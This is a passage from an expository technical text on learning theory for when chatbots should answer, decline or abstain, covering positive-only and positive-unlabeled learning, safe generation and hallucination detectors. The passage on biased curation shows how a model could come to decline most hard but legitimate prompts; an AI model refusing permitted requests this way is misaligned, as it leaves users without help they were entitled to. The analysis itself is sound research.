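1. List the candidates and cross out any that lack an example seen so far. This eventually removes each candidate that misses part of *K*, but it leaves those that are too broad.
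2. Treat each remaining candidate as though it were the output of a language model, and run the detector on it. A candidate that is too broad contains strings outside *K*, so the detector eventually reports a hallucination.
3. Guess the earliest candidate on the list that passes both checks.

A detector would therefore provide a way to reject guesses that are too broad, which the examples can't. For the numbered questions, it would have to determine whether a model that answers everything is making a mistake, and no method can do that from the answered questions. Karbasi and colleagues also claim that no detector exists for the collection of multiples of *i*, but this is an error. The greatest common divisor of the examples identifies those languages, so a detector exists by their own theorem.

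With labelled errors, hallucination detection becomes possible for every countable collection of candidates, meaning any collection that fits on a numbered list. Suppose the detector sees every possible statement, each marked as correct or incorrect. It can report that the model does not hallucinate until it sees a statement that is marked incorrect and that the model would produce, so it changes its verdict at most once.

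Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. The support is fairly weak, because their detector eventually sees every false statement labeled as false, whereas a feedback dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them. They leave open how many negative examples a detector needs.

### Producing valid statements is easier than finding the boundary

A learner may not need to know where the boundary is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require only that it output a new string at each step and that, from some point on, every string it outputs belong to *K*. They prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, including collections whose languages no learner can identify.

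With the numbered questions, the learner can output the number after the largest one it has seen. If question 5 is the exception, the largest number seen will eventually pass 5, and every output after that will be valid, even though the learner never determines whether there was an exception.

The general algorithm must avoid getting stuck on a candidate that is too broad. At step *t* it takes the first *t* candidates on the list and drops any that are missing an example seen so far. It then keeps each remaining candidate that lies inside all the remaining candidates listed before it. These form a chain, each one inside the one before, and the algorithm outputs a new string from the last and smallest. After enough examples, *K* is permanently in the chain, and from then on the last candidate is either *K* or something inside it.

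To stay inside *K*, the algorithm may limit its output to sparser and sparser parts of *K*, and so lose breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early outputs, which can fall outside *K*, to hallucination, and the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of the variety it should.

The guarantee also sets no limit on how many steps it takes for the errors to stop. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) considers languages that contain every string except a finite set, which is like allowing any finite number of exceptions among the numbered questions. The learner will eventually produce only valid strings, but for any number of steps *T*, some such language fits all the examples and makes all *T* of the learner's outputs wrong.

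A chatbot has a harder task than these generators because its users choose the prompts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts, which are strings that the learner must continue. The main version requires every prompt to have arbitrarily long valid continuations under every candidate. A more general version, which gives the algorithm extra computing power, requires only that every prompt have at least one new valid continuation in *K*. Both versions therefore exclude prompts for which the right response is to produce nothing.

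Even with those prompts excluded, no fixed number of examples is enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe two languages that both contain every string beginning with *a*. One also contains the odd-length strings beginning with *b*, and the other contains the even-length ones. An adversary can show any number of strings beginning with *a* and then give *b* as the prompt, and the examples contain no information about how to continue it. A model fine-tuned on trivia and then asked about medicine might be in a similar position, unless it had already learned something that connected the two.

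### When there may be nothing safe to say

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful language *H*, which may overlap with *K*. The learner sees strings from both languages, each marked with the language it came from. It has to produce new strings that are in *K* but not in *H*. If there are only finitely many such strings, or none, it has to output a special symbol meaning that it has nothing safe to say.

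Safe generation is provably at least as hard as identifying a language, and so impossible in general. If a safe generator existed, a learner could give it candidate *A* as the language and candidate *B* as the harmful set. If *A* lies inside *B*, nothing safe remains, and the generator eventually outputs only the symbol for that case. By comparing pairs this way, the learner could sort the candidates so that each comes before any larger one that contains it. It could then guess the earliest candidate that fits the examples. This method of starting narrow would work for every countable collection.

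Labelled harmful strings don't help here, although labelled errors do help with detection. Detection differs because Karbasi and colleagues' detector receives a label for every string, whereas here a string outside both *K* and *H* never appears. A string from *K* may also turn up later as harmful, so seeing it once doesn't show that it is safe. This is another reason to doubt that a limited set of negative examples brings the benefits of a complete one.

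The problem becomes solvable if every possible pairing of a language with a harmful set leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner then never has to consider that there might be nothing safe to say. In a sense, the hard part is knowing when to decline. But the learner's symbol for declining applies to the whole language at once, whereas a chatbot declines particular requests, and the theorem doesn't settle how hard that is.

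### Why likelihood doesn't pick the safe answer

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to SFT. The learner sees questions, each with one correct answer, though other answers may also be correct. It must then give a correct answer to each new question from the same source. The learner starts with a finite set of hypotheses about which answers are correct, one of which is true.

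Suppose a company wants dates written as "3 May 1931", and all its example responses follow this style. The examples fit both the hypothesis that only this style is acceptable and the hypothesis that "May 3, 1931" is fine too. SFT maximises the likelihood of the example responses, which depends only on how the model responds to questions in the training set. A model could therefore reach the maximum and still write "May 3, 1931" in response to every other question. If most of the questions it later receives aren't in the training set, it can be wrong nearly all the time, however large that set is.

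This result applies to some of the models that maximise the likelihood. A real network would probably carry the day-first style over to new questions, because networks tend to respond to similar prompts in similar ways. But that would depend on how the network generalises, and the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

Restricting the model to simple behaviour doesn't fix the problem. Joshi and colleagues also consider models that spread their probability evenly over all the answers that one hypothesis allows. Suppose that eleven answers to a question are correct, but the example responses always give the same one, "A". A rival hypothesis allows "A" and nine wrong answers. The rival gives "A" a probability of 1/10, while the true hypothesis gives it 1/11, so maximum likelihood selects the rival, and the resulting model is right only 10% of the time. More examples increase the rival's advantage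 in likelihood.

In both cases the learner can do better by giving an answer that is correct under *every* hypothesis that still fits, which is "3 May 1931" in one case and "A" in the other. If no such answer exists, the learner can give the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses accept. Each mistake then eliminates at least one hypothesis when the correct answer arrives, so with *N* hypotheses the learner makes at most *N* − 1 mistakes.

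Joshi and colleagues reduce this to log<sub>2</sub> *N* by weighting the votes. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it. When it then sees an example answer to the same question, it updates the weights:

- If a hypothesis rejects the example answer, its weight drops to zero.
- If it accepts the example answer but rejects the learner's own, its weight doubles.
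- If it accepts both, its weight stays the same.

The learner doubles these weights without knowing whether its answer was wrong. Its answer had at least as much weight behind it as the example answer, so the update removes at least as much weight as it adds. The total therefore can't rise, but the weight of the true hypothesis doubles with every mistake. After *M* mistakes it is 2<sup>*M*</sup>, which can't exceed the starting total of *N*. With a million hypotheses, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, compared with a limit of 999,999 for the simple vote.

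So correct examples alone can be enough to learn to answer well, if the learner uses them differently from SFT. In the always-correct case, Joshi and colleagues assume that every question has a correct answer, but "I don't know" can mathematically count as the correct answer to some questions. The guarantee would then cover declines when the model learns from good-only data, provided that the declines in the data are right for that model. It wouldn't cover them with answer-only data, because it applies only to questions from the same source as the training set, and that source contains no questions that call for a decline.

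### The closure rule

Theorists mostly work out how many examples a learner needs using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the version in which every example comes from the good side. It cites Valiant's remark that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but may prefer not to do so for non-elephants. Much the same is true of the questions a model can't answer, which have little else in common.

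Let *D* be the distribution of cases that the learner will face, good and bad together, and let *h*\* be the true set of good cases, which belongs to a known class *H*. The learner gets *n* random examples from the good part of *D*. It outputs a set *ĥ* of cases to accept, and with probability at least 1 − δ this has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat{h}(x) \neq h^*(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The number *n* may depend on ε and δ, but it has to work for every *D* and every *h*\* in the class. The learner never sees a bad case, but accepting one counts as an error.

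The natural method is to accept a case only if every hypothesis that fits the examples *S* accepts it. The resulting set is the closure of *S*:

$$\mathrm{Clos}_H(S) = \bigcap_{h \in H,\; S \subseteq h} h$$

The true set is one of the hypotheses that fit, so the closure lies inside it and the rule never accepts a bad case. Its only errors are rejecting good cases. A model that answers the cases the rule accepts and abstains on the rest therefore avoids bad cases, but its coverage is lower because it also abstains on some good ones.

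**Rectangles.** Suppose that a pharmacy's chatbot may give the standard dose of a medicine to people within some range of ages and some range of weights. On a chart of age against weight, the good cases fill a rectangle with upright sides. The chatbot's developers have only a record of people for whom the standard dose was right:

| Age | Weight |
|---|---|
| 25 | 60 kg |
| 33 | 55 kg |
| 40 | 85 kg |
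| 62 | 70 kg |

The closure of these four points is the smallest rectangle that contains them, because every other rectangle that contains them also contains that one. It runs from 25 to 62 years and from 55 to 85 kg. The chatbot answers a 50-year-old who weighs 75 kg and refers a 70-year-old who weighs 72 kg to the pharmacist.

The cost is easy to calculate. Take *n* examples and one new good case. The new case has the highest age of them all with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and the lowest with the same probability, so its age falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/(*n* + 1). If there are *k* features that vary independently, the average share of good cases that the rule turns away is

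$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{n+1}\right)^k$$

| Examples | 2 features | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4% | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 999 | 0.4% | 2% | 86% |
| 99,999 | 0.004% | 0.02% | 2% |

A few hundred examples are plenty when there are two features, but with a thousand features, nearly every new case is unusual in some respect. The rule therefore declines almost everything unless the training set is very large.

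The guarantee of never accepting a bad case holds only if the true boundary is a rectangle in these features. If the standard dose is also wrong for people who take blood thinners, the chatbot will still give it to them, because the record contains only ages and weights.

**Half-planes.** Suppose the good cases are those on one side of a straight line, as when someone adds up a weighted score and applies a cut-off. Half-planes are one of the easiest classes to learn from labelled examples on both sides of the line, but they are impossible to learn from examples on only one side.

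The closure of a set of points under half-planes is their convex hull, the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them. If a million equally common good cases are spaced around a circle and a training set of 1,000 is drawn from them, the hull of the training points contains none of the other cases, so the rule declines at least 99.9% of good cases.

A learner that accepts more freely does no better in the worst case. To do well on the circle, it has to accept most of the points it hasn't seen. For any unseen point that it would usually accept, some half-plane contains all the other points and excludes that one. If this half-plane is the true boundary, and half of all the cases the learner will face fall on the excluded point, the examples will still look much as they did before, because they come only from the good side. The learner will probably accept the excluded point again,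 and so be wrong on half of all cases. More examples don't solve the problem, because the circle could have far more points than there are examples.

Learnability from positive examples depends on how complicated the closures can become. The intersection of two rectangles is another rectangle (or empty), but intersections of half-planes are polygons with any number of corners. Theorists measure this complexity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can divide up in every possible way. It is 4 for rectangles, 3 for half-planes and infinite for polygons. In general, a class is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when the finite intersections of its members have finite VC dimension, a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues trace to work by Gereb-Graus in 1989.

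That theorem lets the learner output a set from outside the class, such as a polygon. Ben-David and colleagues characterised the classes for which the learner can always output a member. These classes have finite VC dimension and, for any sample, a bounded-length list of hypotheses that fit it, with each point outside the closure belonging to only a few of them. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) proves that the standard axioms of mathematics can fail to settle whether a learner that uses no randomness can do this, even for a class of VC dimension two.

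### What carries over to language models

*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that the limit framework deliberately omits statistical assumptions and implementation details to isolate what the examples themselves make possible. Karbasi and colleagues argue that such simplifications make a negative result stronger. Their learner has unlimited computing power and perfectly clean data, so if it can't detect hallucinations, a real system should find the task even harder. They also note that the adversary isn't essential, because the results also hold for examples drawn at random.

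That argument doesn't extend to prior knowledge. The impossibility results apply to collections that contain the wrong kind of candidate rules, and a developer has no particular reason to think that a pretrained model gives equal weight to "answer everything", "answer everything except question 5" and a million similar rules. Even if the fine-tuning data contains only positive examples, the pretraining data includes forum posts in which people admit ignorance, corrections of false claims, and probably many refusals.

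The standard of success is also very strict. Karbasi and colleagues' detector must catch a model that would produce even one false statement among infinitely many, though most users would accept a low error rate. They suggest detecting only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, but leave this for future work. The half-plane example also relies on an extreme case, a distribution that puts half of all cases on a single point missing from the training data. The next section covers what is possible when the distribution must be smoother or the learner also gets unlabeled examples.

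Their model also has no prompts, which matters more for declining than for hallucination. A question that a chatbot should decline has no answer in the set of correct statements. A learner that only produces statements can avoid the question, but a chatbot has to respond when somebody asks it.

The closure rule carries over as an idea, because it shows that one-sided data can support a sensible policy for declining, in which the model answers only where every reasonable reading of the examples agrees. The work on recognising unfamiliar inputs, described later, has much the same aim. But how much the model answers depends entirely on which readings count as reasonable. With the numbered questions, any unseen question might be the exception, so the closure is just the training set and the model would decline everything new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a collection with the same property,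 made of arithmetic progressions with arbitrary extra numbers mixed in.

Prior knowledge can greatly narrow the set of boundaries that fit the examples. Half-planes can't be learned from one side because the line could run in any direction. But if the model already has a score for how risky or unfamiliar a question is, and only the cut-off is unknown, the closure rule answers any question that scores no higher than the highest-scoring training example. After *n* examples, a new good question scores higher than all of them with probability at most 1/(*n* + 1), so after 999 examples the rule would decline about one good question in a thousand. It would never answer a bad question if every bad question scored higher than every good one.

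SFT on answer-only data doesn't apply this rule, even when the model has such a score. The data contain no declines, so a model that answers at every score can reach the same loss as one that stops answering at the right score.

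## What missing examples tell a learner

In Gold's model, a learner can conclude nothing from the examples it hasn't seen, because the adversary may be holding them back. But if the examples are drawn at random from a known source, a gap among them is evidence.

Suppose one policy answers every request and another declines 5% of them, but the learner doesn't know which 5%. The learner sees 100 requests, drawn at random from everything users ask, and all 100 have answers. This outcome is certain under the first policy and has a probability of 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.006, under the second, so the evidence favours always answering by about 169 to 1.

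Now suppose the dataset's builder removed every request that calls for a decline. Both policies would then be certain to produce 100 answers, so the data favour neither. Even a suspicion of filtering weakens the evidence a lot. If the learner thinks there is a 10% chance of a filter, the 100 answers are at least 10% likely under the policy that sometimes declines. The data therefore can't favour the other policy by more than 10 to 1, however many answers the learner sees.

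The odds change again if the learner has a specific 5% of requests in mind, such as requests for help with a crime, and none of the 100 examples is one of them. In an unfiltered sample, the examples are equally probable whether or not the model should decline those requests. But if the curators drew only from requests that should be answered, a rule against helping with crimes makes that pool 5% smaller. Each example is then 1/0.95 times as probable under the rule, and 100 of them favour it by 169 to 1.

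| Source of the prompts | Learner doesn't know which 5% | Learner has a specific 5% in mind and sees no example of it |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 169 to 1 against declining | even |
| Only requests that should be answered | even | 169 to 1 for declining |

So the same 100 answers can be evidence for or against declining, depending on how the curators collected them. To reach the bottom-right result, the learner also has to know that the missing requests make up 5% of what users ask, a figure that answer-only data don't include.

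### How children learn what not to say

Linguists call the absence of an expected form indirect negative evidence. Children hear "she gave the museum a painting" and "she donated a painting to the museum", but not "she donated the museum a painting", and most of them end up avoiding that last pattern without anyone correcting them. If "donate" allowed the pattern and appeared in it 20% of the time, a child who heard the verb 20 times would have only about a 1% chance of never hearing the pattern.

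The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum called a general version of this the size principle. If *n* examples come at random from the true set, a hypothesis *h* that fits them all gives them a probability of

$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

where |*h*| is the number of items in the set. Up to 100 there are 25 multiples of 4 and 50 even numbers. After ten examples that are all multiples of 4, the narrower hypothesis is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as probable as the wider one, given equal starting odds. In Gold's model no example could ever count against "even numbers", but here every example does.

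In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proved a more general result. Their ideal learner gives some weight to every computable source of text, and more to simpler sources. If the text comes from such a source, the learner's total overgeneralisation, meaning the probability it puts on continuations that can't occur, stays finite however long the text runs. No real computer can run this learner exactly, but the proof shows that positive examples can be enough when they come from a stable random source.

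The guarantee is about predicting more text from the same source. If that source is a dataset containing only answers, the ideal learner will correctly predict that the next response is also an answer. A chatbot that acted on this prediction would answer even when it should refuse or abstain.

SFT has the same problem. Its loss depends on how probable the responses are given the prompts, not on which prompts are missing. If a model gives declining a probability of 5% on every training prompt, this adds at least 0.051 to the loss per prompt, or 5.1 over 100 prompts, which is the natural log of the 169-to-1 ratio. Training therefore lowers the probability of declining on those prompts, whether or not a filter removed the others. How far this change spreads to prompts outside the dataset depends on how the model generalises, but answer-only data may well teach a model not to decline, as well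 as failing to teach it when to decline.

### Adding unlabeled examples

A learner can find out which requests are missing by comparing the answered prompts with an unlabeled sample of everything users ask. Researchers call this positive-unlabeled (PU) learning.

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) uses a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. The database contained no examples of proteins that didn't belong in it. When asked for some, a biologist could only reply "all other proteins", but Elkan and Noto identified 348 proteins that did belong among 4,906 unlisted ones.

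For a chatbot, the positives could be the prompts in a curated answer-only dataset, and the unlabeled examples could be raw user prompts. Let *y* = 1 if a prompt *x* should get an answer, and *s* = 1 if the curators included it with one. Elkan and Noto assume that curators never include a prompt that calls for a decline, and that they include every other prompt with the same probability *c*. Then

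$$P(s{=}1 \mid x) = P(y{=}1 \mid x)\,P(s{=}1 \mid y{=}1, x) = c\,P(y{=}1 \mid x)$$

An ordinary classifier can estimate the left-hand side by learning to tell the curated prompts from the rest. Dividing its output by *c* gives the probability that the prompt should get an answer. If *c* is 0.2, it might work out like this:

| Prompt | Classifier's output | Output divided by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| How do I plan a week's meals? | 0.19 | 0.95 |
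| How do I open a car without the key? | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door? | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A developer who skipped the correction and declined whenever the output fell below 0.5, instead of the right cut-off of 0.1, would decline all three. An accurate classifier never outputs more than 0.2 here, because even a perfectly good prompt has only a one-in-five chance of being in the dataset.

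To estimate *c*, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over held-out labelled examples. This works if the labelled examples are clear cases, because the classifier should then output about *c* for each one. They tested this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, with labels on 20% of the positives, and got an estimate of 0.193 from only 20 held-out examples.

When declines are rare, a small error in *c* can cause a large relative error in the estimated share of prompts that call for one. Suppose the curators included 19,000 prompts out of 100,000. If *c* is 0.2, 95,000 of the prompts should get answers and the other 5,000, or 5%, call for a decline. That share falls to zero if *c* is 0.19 and rises to 24% if *c* is 0.25.

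The estimate also requires the curated prompts to come from the same pool as the raw ones, but a developer is more likely to have a curated dataset from one place and chat logs from another. Elkan and Noto point out that in that case the proportion of positives can't be identified from the data, so the developer needs another assumption or an outside estimate.

### Correcting the loss

Another approach is to correct the training loss itself. Let α be the proportion of raw prompts that should get answers. A developer without labelled bad prompts can't directly measure how well a classifier declines them. But the raw prompts are a mixture of good and bad, so the developer can treat all of them as calls for a decline and subtract what the good ones contribute:

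$$(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{bad}}^{\text{decline}} = R_{\text{raw}}^{\text{decline}} - \alpha\,R_{\text{good}}^{\text{decline}}$$

Each *R* is the average loss on one kind of prompt, computed as if "decline" were the correct label. The data for the last term come from the curated prompts. Adding α times the ordinary loss for answering good prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the loss with full labels.

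A large network can drive this estimate below zero by memorising the curated prompts. It then assigns a probability near 1 that each one should get an answer, which makes the last term very large. With α = 0.95, a raw loss of 3 and a good-prompt loss of 5, the right-hand side is 3 − 4.75 = −1.75. A true average loss of this kind cannot be negative, but training will keep lowering the estimate. Ryuichi Kiryo and colleagues proposed a simple fix in 2017, the non-negative risk estimator, which sets the right-hand side to zero whenever it is negative.

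### When curators pick the easy prompts

These corrections assume that curators choose at random among the prompts that should get answers, which is probably false. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who review model outputs tend to focus on fluent or high-impact ones and skip weak or ambiguous ones. Someone collecting model answers has similar reasons to choose a question about pasta over one about mixing painkillers.

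Suppose three-quarters of the good prompts are easy and the rest are hard, and that curators include 26% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones. They include 20% overall, so *c* is still 0.2. For a hard prompt that definitely should get an answer, the corrected probability is 0.02/0.2, or 10%. For an easy one it is 130%, which isn't a valid probability. A model that used these estimates would decline nearly all the hard prompts, so its false refusals would fall on the questions where users most need a careful answer.

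*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) describes a case in which some of this is recoverable. If positives are less likely to be labeled the more they resemble negatives, the classifier still ranks examples in the right order. Hard prompts would score below easy ones but above harmful ones, so the developer would only have to move the cut-off. Choosing the right one would still take some extra information, such as labels on a few borderline prompts.

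The ranking can fail if curators choose examples by topic. If they exclude medicine, medical questions and requests for help with burglary both have zero chance of inclusion, and nothing in the data distinguishes them.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) gives a statistical test for random labelling. The test first guesses that the unlabelled examples the classifier scores highest are positive. It then repeatedly assigns fake labels at random to the guessed positives and checks whether the real labelled examples differ from the whole group by more than the fake ones do. The test needs the proportion of positives as an input, which still has to be estimated. It could also miss an entire topic that the curators avoided, because the classifier would score those prompts low and leave them out of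 the guessed positives.

### How many examples it takes

Unlabeled examples make the half-plane problem from the previous section solvable. There, the learner never saw the bad point, even though it made up half of all cases. In an unlabeled sample, that point appears about half the time. The learner can therefore choose the rule that accepts the fewest unlabeled examples among those that accept every labeled example.

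Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) analyse this method in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* and trace it to work by Liu and colleagues in 2002. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the class of rules and ε the error the learner will tolerate. If some rule in the class makes no mistakes and the positives come at random, then about *d*/ε positive examples and *d*/ε unlabeled ones are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For half-planes and an error of 1%, *d*/ε is 300. The learner doesn't have to know the proportion of positives.

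They also prove that the number of positives can't be much smaller. For some classes, no number of positives can make up for a lack of unlabeled examples, and these are exactly the classes that the previous section showed can't be learned from positives alone.

Biased labelling does less damage here than to Elkan and Noto's correction. The number of positives needed rises to about *d*/(*r*ε), where *r* is smaller the more the labelled examples under-represent some of the good cases. In the example above, hard prompts are 25% of the good prompts but only 2.5% of the curated ones, so *r* is about 0.1 and the learner needs about ten times as many positives. If curators leave out a topic completely, *r* can be zero, in which case no number of examples is enough.

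All this assumes that some rule in the class is perfect, which is unlikely for something as messy as deciding what a chatbot should answer. Without that assumption, a learner that knows α can still get within ε of the best rule, using about *d*/ε<sup>2</sup> examples of each kind. A learner that doesn't know α can only guarantee an error close to

$$\frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)}{\min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)} \times \text{the error of the best rule}$$

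and Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no method can improve on this factor in general. If half of the prompts call for a decline, the factor is 1 and the learner loses nothing. But if 5% do, the factor is 19. When the best rule is wrong on 1% of prompts, the guarantee allows an error of 19%, whereas a model that never declined would be wrong on only 5%. So the guarantee is weakest when declines are rare, as they probably are for most chatbots.

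### Using someone else's prompts

A developer may not have a sample of the requests that the model will actually get, especially before release. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, show that a rough substitute will do. Let *D*\* be the true distribution of requests and *D* a reference distribution, such as logs from another company's chatbot. They require that, for every set of requests *S*,

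$$D^*(S) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\, D(S)^{1/q}$$

for known constants σ between 0 and 1 and *q* of at least 1. Put simply, anything common among the real requests must not be too rare in the reference sample. If half of the reference sample is real traffic and the other half is junk, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and *q* = 1.

Under this condition, every class with finite VC dimension is learnable from positive examples and reference samples. The learner needs about *d*/(εσ)<sup>2*q*</sup> of each, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For half-planes, an error of 5% and the half-junk reference sample, it needs about 4,800 of each when *q* = 1 and nearly 8 million when *q* = 2, so the number needed depends heavily on the quality of the match.

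With reference examples, the learner can't simply accept as few as possible, as it did with real traffic. Suppose 30% of the reference prompts are harmless puzzles that the chatbot's real users never send, and 10% are requests for help with fraud. A rule that declines the puzzles and answers the fraud requests accepts all the labelled examples, since none of them is a puzzle, and accepts fewer reference prompts than the correct rule does. Lee and colleagues show that standard empirical risk minimisation fails in their setting, and replace it with an iterative method called Pessimistic-ERM. The rule it produces may lie outside the original class, and they prove that this is unavoidable.

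For refusals, the smoothness condition means that the reference logs must contain the kinds of harmful request that the model will receive. If a new trick for extracting dangerous information is common after release but absent from the logs, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies. For abstention, the learner would also need features that indicate which questions the model can answer correctly, and the text of the questions may not provide them.

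### Uses with language models

Researchers have applied these ideas to several problems with language models, but mostly to finding bad outputs rather than to deciding when to decline.

*VLMGuard* (2024) is the closest match to the condition for refusing. It trains a detector of malicious prompts for models that take both images and text. It treats the prompts users send after deployment as an unlabeled mixture of benign and malicious ones, provisionally divides them into two groups, and trains a small classifier on these noisy labels. A chatbot could refuse whatever the classifier flags, but the classifier alone doesn't determine how many harmless requests the chatbot would also refuse.

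Another approach learns from what users do with a model's responses. A response that a user copies is probably good, but one that the user doesn't copy may be good or bad. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats copied responses as positive and the rest as unlabeled. Because people copy facts more often than small talk, the method estimates both the quality of each response and the chance that a user would copy it if it were good. The paper tests the method on copying simulated from existing ratings of responses. On a safety dataset, its reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated every uncopied response as bad.

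They then used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.93 with their reward model and 0.84 with the naive one. The result is relevant to refusal because refusing is one way to respond safely, but it doesn't show that the model learned *when* to refuse, since a model that refused everything would presumably also score well. During training, the model also received scores on its own responses, which SFT doesn't provide.

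**HaloScope.** For factual errors, the unlabeled data can be the model's own answers. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, collect a model's answers to a set of questions without marking which are true. For each answer they take an internal activation vector **f**<sub>*i*</sub>, subtract the average vector, and use singular value decomposition to find the *k* directions **v**<sub>*j*</sub> along which the vectors vary most. Each answer then gets the score

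$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\,\langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{v}_j\rangle^2$$

where σ<sub>*j*</sub> is the singular value for that direction. The idea is that most answers are true and the false ones lie further from the centre. Answers above a threshold become provisional falsehoods, the rest become provisional truths, and a small neural network learns to tell the two groups apart.

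Du and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so that guessing would score 50%. With Llama 2 7B Chat, they found:

| Question set | HaloScope | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78.6% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| CoQA | 76.4% | 74.7% |
| TyDi QA | 94.0% | 80.4% |

On TruthfulQA, a detector trained with full labels reached 81.0%, only 2.4 points more than HaloScope. But HaloScope also used some labels. Du and colleagues chose the network layer, the number of directions and the threshold using 100 labelled question-and-answer pairs. That is a fairly large number, since TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and about 500 remained as unlabeled data after they set aside a quarter for testing.

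HaloScope detects errors after the model has answered. Du and colleagues don't train the model to say that it doesn't know. A developer could use HaloScope for abstention by withholding answers that score badly, but would have to choose a cut-off and accept that some true answers would be withheld too.

Zhang and colleagues apply PU learning to language models that judge other models' responses. They treat judgements that match a human's as positive and unchecked judgements as unlabeled, then reverse the unchecked judgements that look least like the positives. For a Mistral judge, agreement with humans rose by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the type of question. For a Qwen judge, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 6.9. These tests split the human-checked data at random, so they don't show how well the method works under the selective reviewing that motivated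 it.

**Preference optimisation.** *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) deals with radiologists' reports that leave out some findings visible in the image. A model trained to imitate these reports learns to leave out such findings too. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of images and found that the original reports had omitted 11% of cases of fluid around the lungs and 44% of cases of enlarged heart.

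Kobayashi and colleagues start with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one. For each image, another language model edits a draft report into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that doesn't. Standard DPO would train the model to prefer the version without the finding whenever the original report left it out. Their method, PU-DPO, treats those cases as unlabeled and uses the corrected loss described above.

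In one experiment, up to 30% of the mentions were removed at random, and PU-DPO was given the true proportion of positives. It still reported about 76% of the findings that were present, while standard DPO reported fewer as omissions increased. With real omissions, PU-DPO's correction didn't help for enlarged hearts. A statistical test showed that the reported cases of enlarged heart differed from the omitted ones, so the omissions weren't random. The test found no such difference for the other two conditions.

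PU-DPO deals with findings that a report should have mentioned rather than with declining, but the same loss might suit good-only data in which annotators sometimes answered when they should have abstained. The abstentions would be the positives, and the answered prompts would be unlabeled, since an answer in the data doesn't prove that abstaining would have been wrong. The loss couldn't work with answer-only data, which contain no abstentions to serve as positives.

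## Recognising unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone

A developer who has only answered prompts, with no other requests for comparison, can still check whether a new prompt resembles the answered ones and have the chatbot decline if it doesn't. This needs no examples of declining, because the developer writes the rule for declining and uses the data only to determine what is familiar.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop for one way to do this. The developer trains a predictive model and fits a second model to estimate *p*(*x*), the density of the training inputs around *x*. The system refuses to predict wherever this density is too low, because the predictive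 model probably saw too few examples there to be reliable.

For a chatbot, the developer could turn each training prompt into a vector of numbers (an embedding), estimate the density of those vectors, and set a threshold that 5% of held-out training prompts fall below. The chatbot would then decline about 5% of prompts like those in training, along with any unfamiliar prompts that fall below the threshold. SFT alone doesn't produce such a detector.

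### When detection is possible

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learner can recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. With a single familiar class, this is a version of the positive-only PAC learning described earlier. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches that of the best available rule as familiar examples accumulate. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, in any proportion.

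If any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible, detection isn't learnable, because the two may overlap. Suppose a clinic trains a chatbot on its own patients' questions and wants it to decline questions from other clinics' patients. Both groups ask "What time do you open?" If 10% of the people who ask this belong to another clinic, the best policy is to answer, and if 90% do, the best policy is to decline. Either way, the best policy is wrong 10% of the time. But the training data come only from the clinic's own patients, so they are the same in both cases, however much the clinic collects. Whether the chatbot learns to answer or to decline, it will be wrong 90% of the time in one of the two cases.

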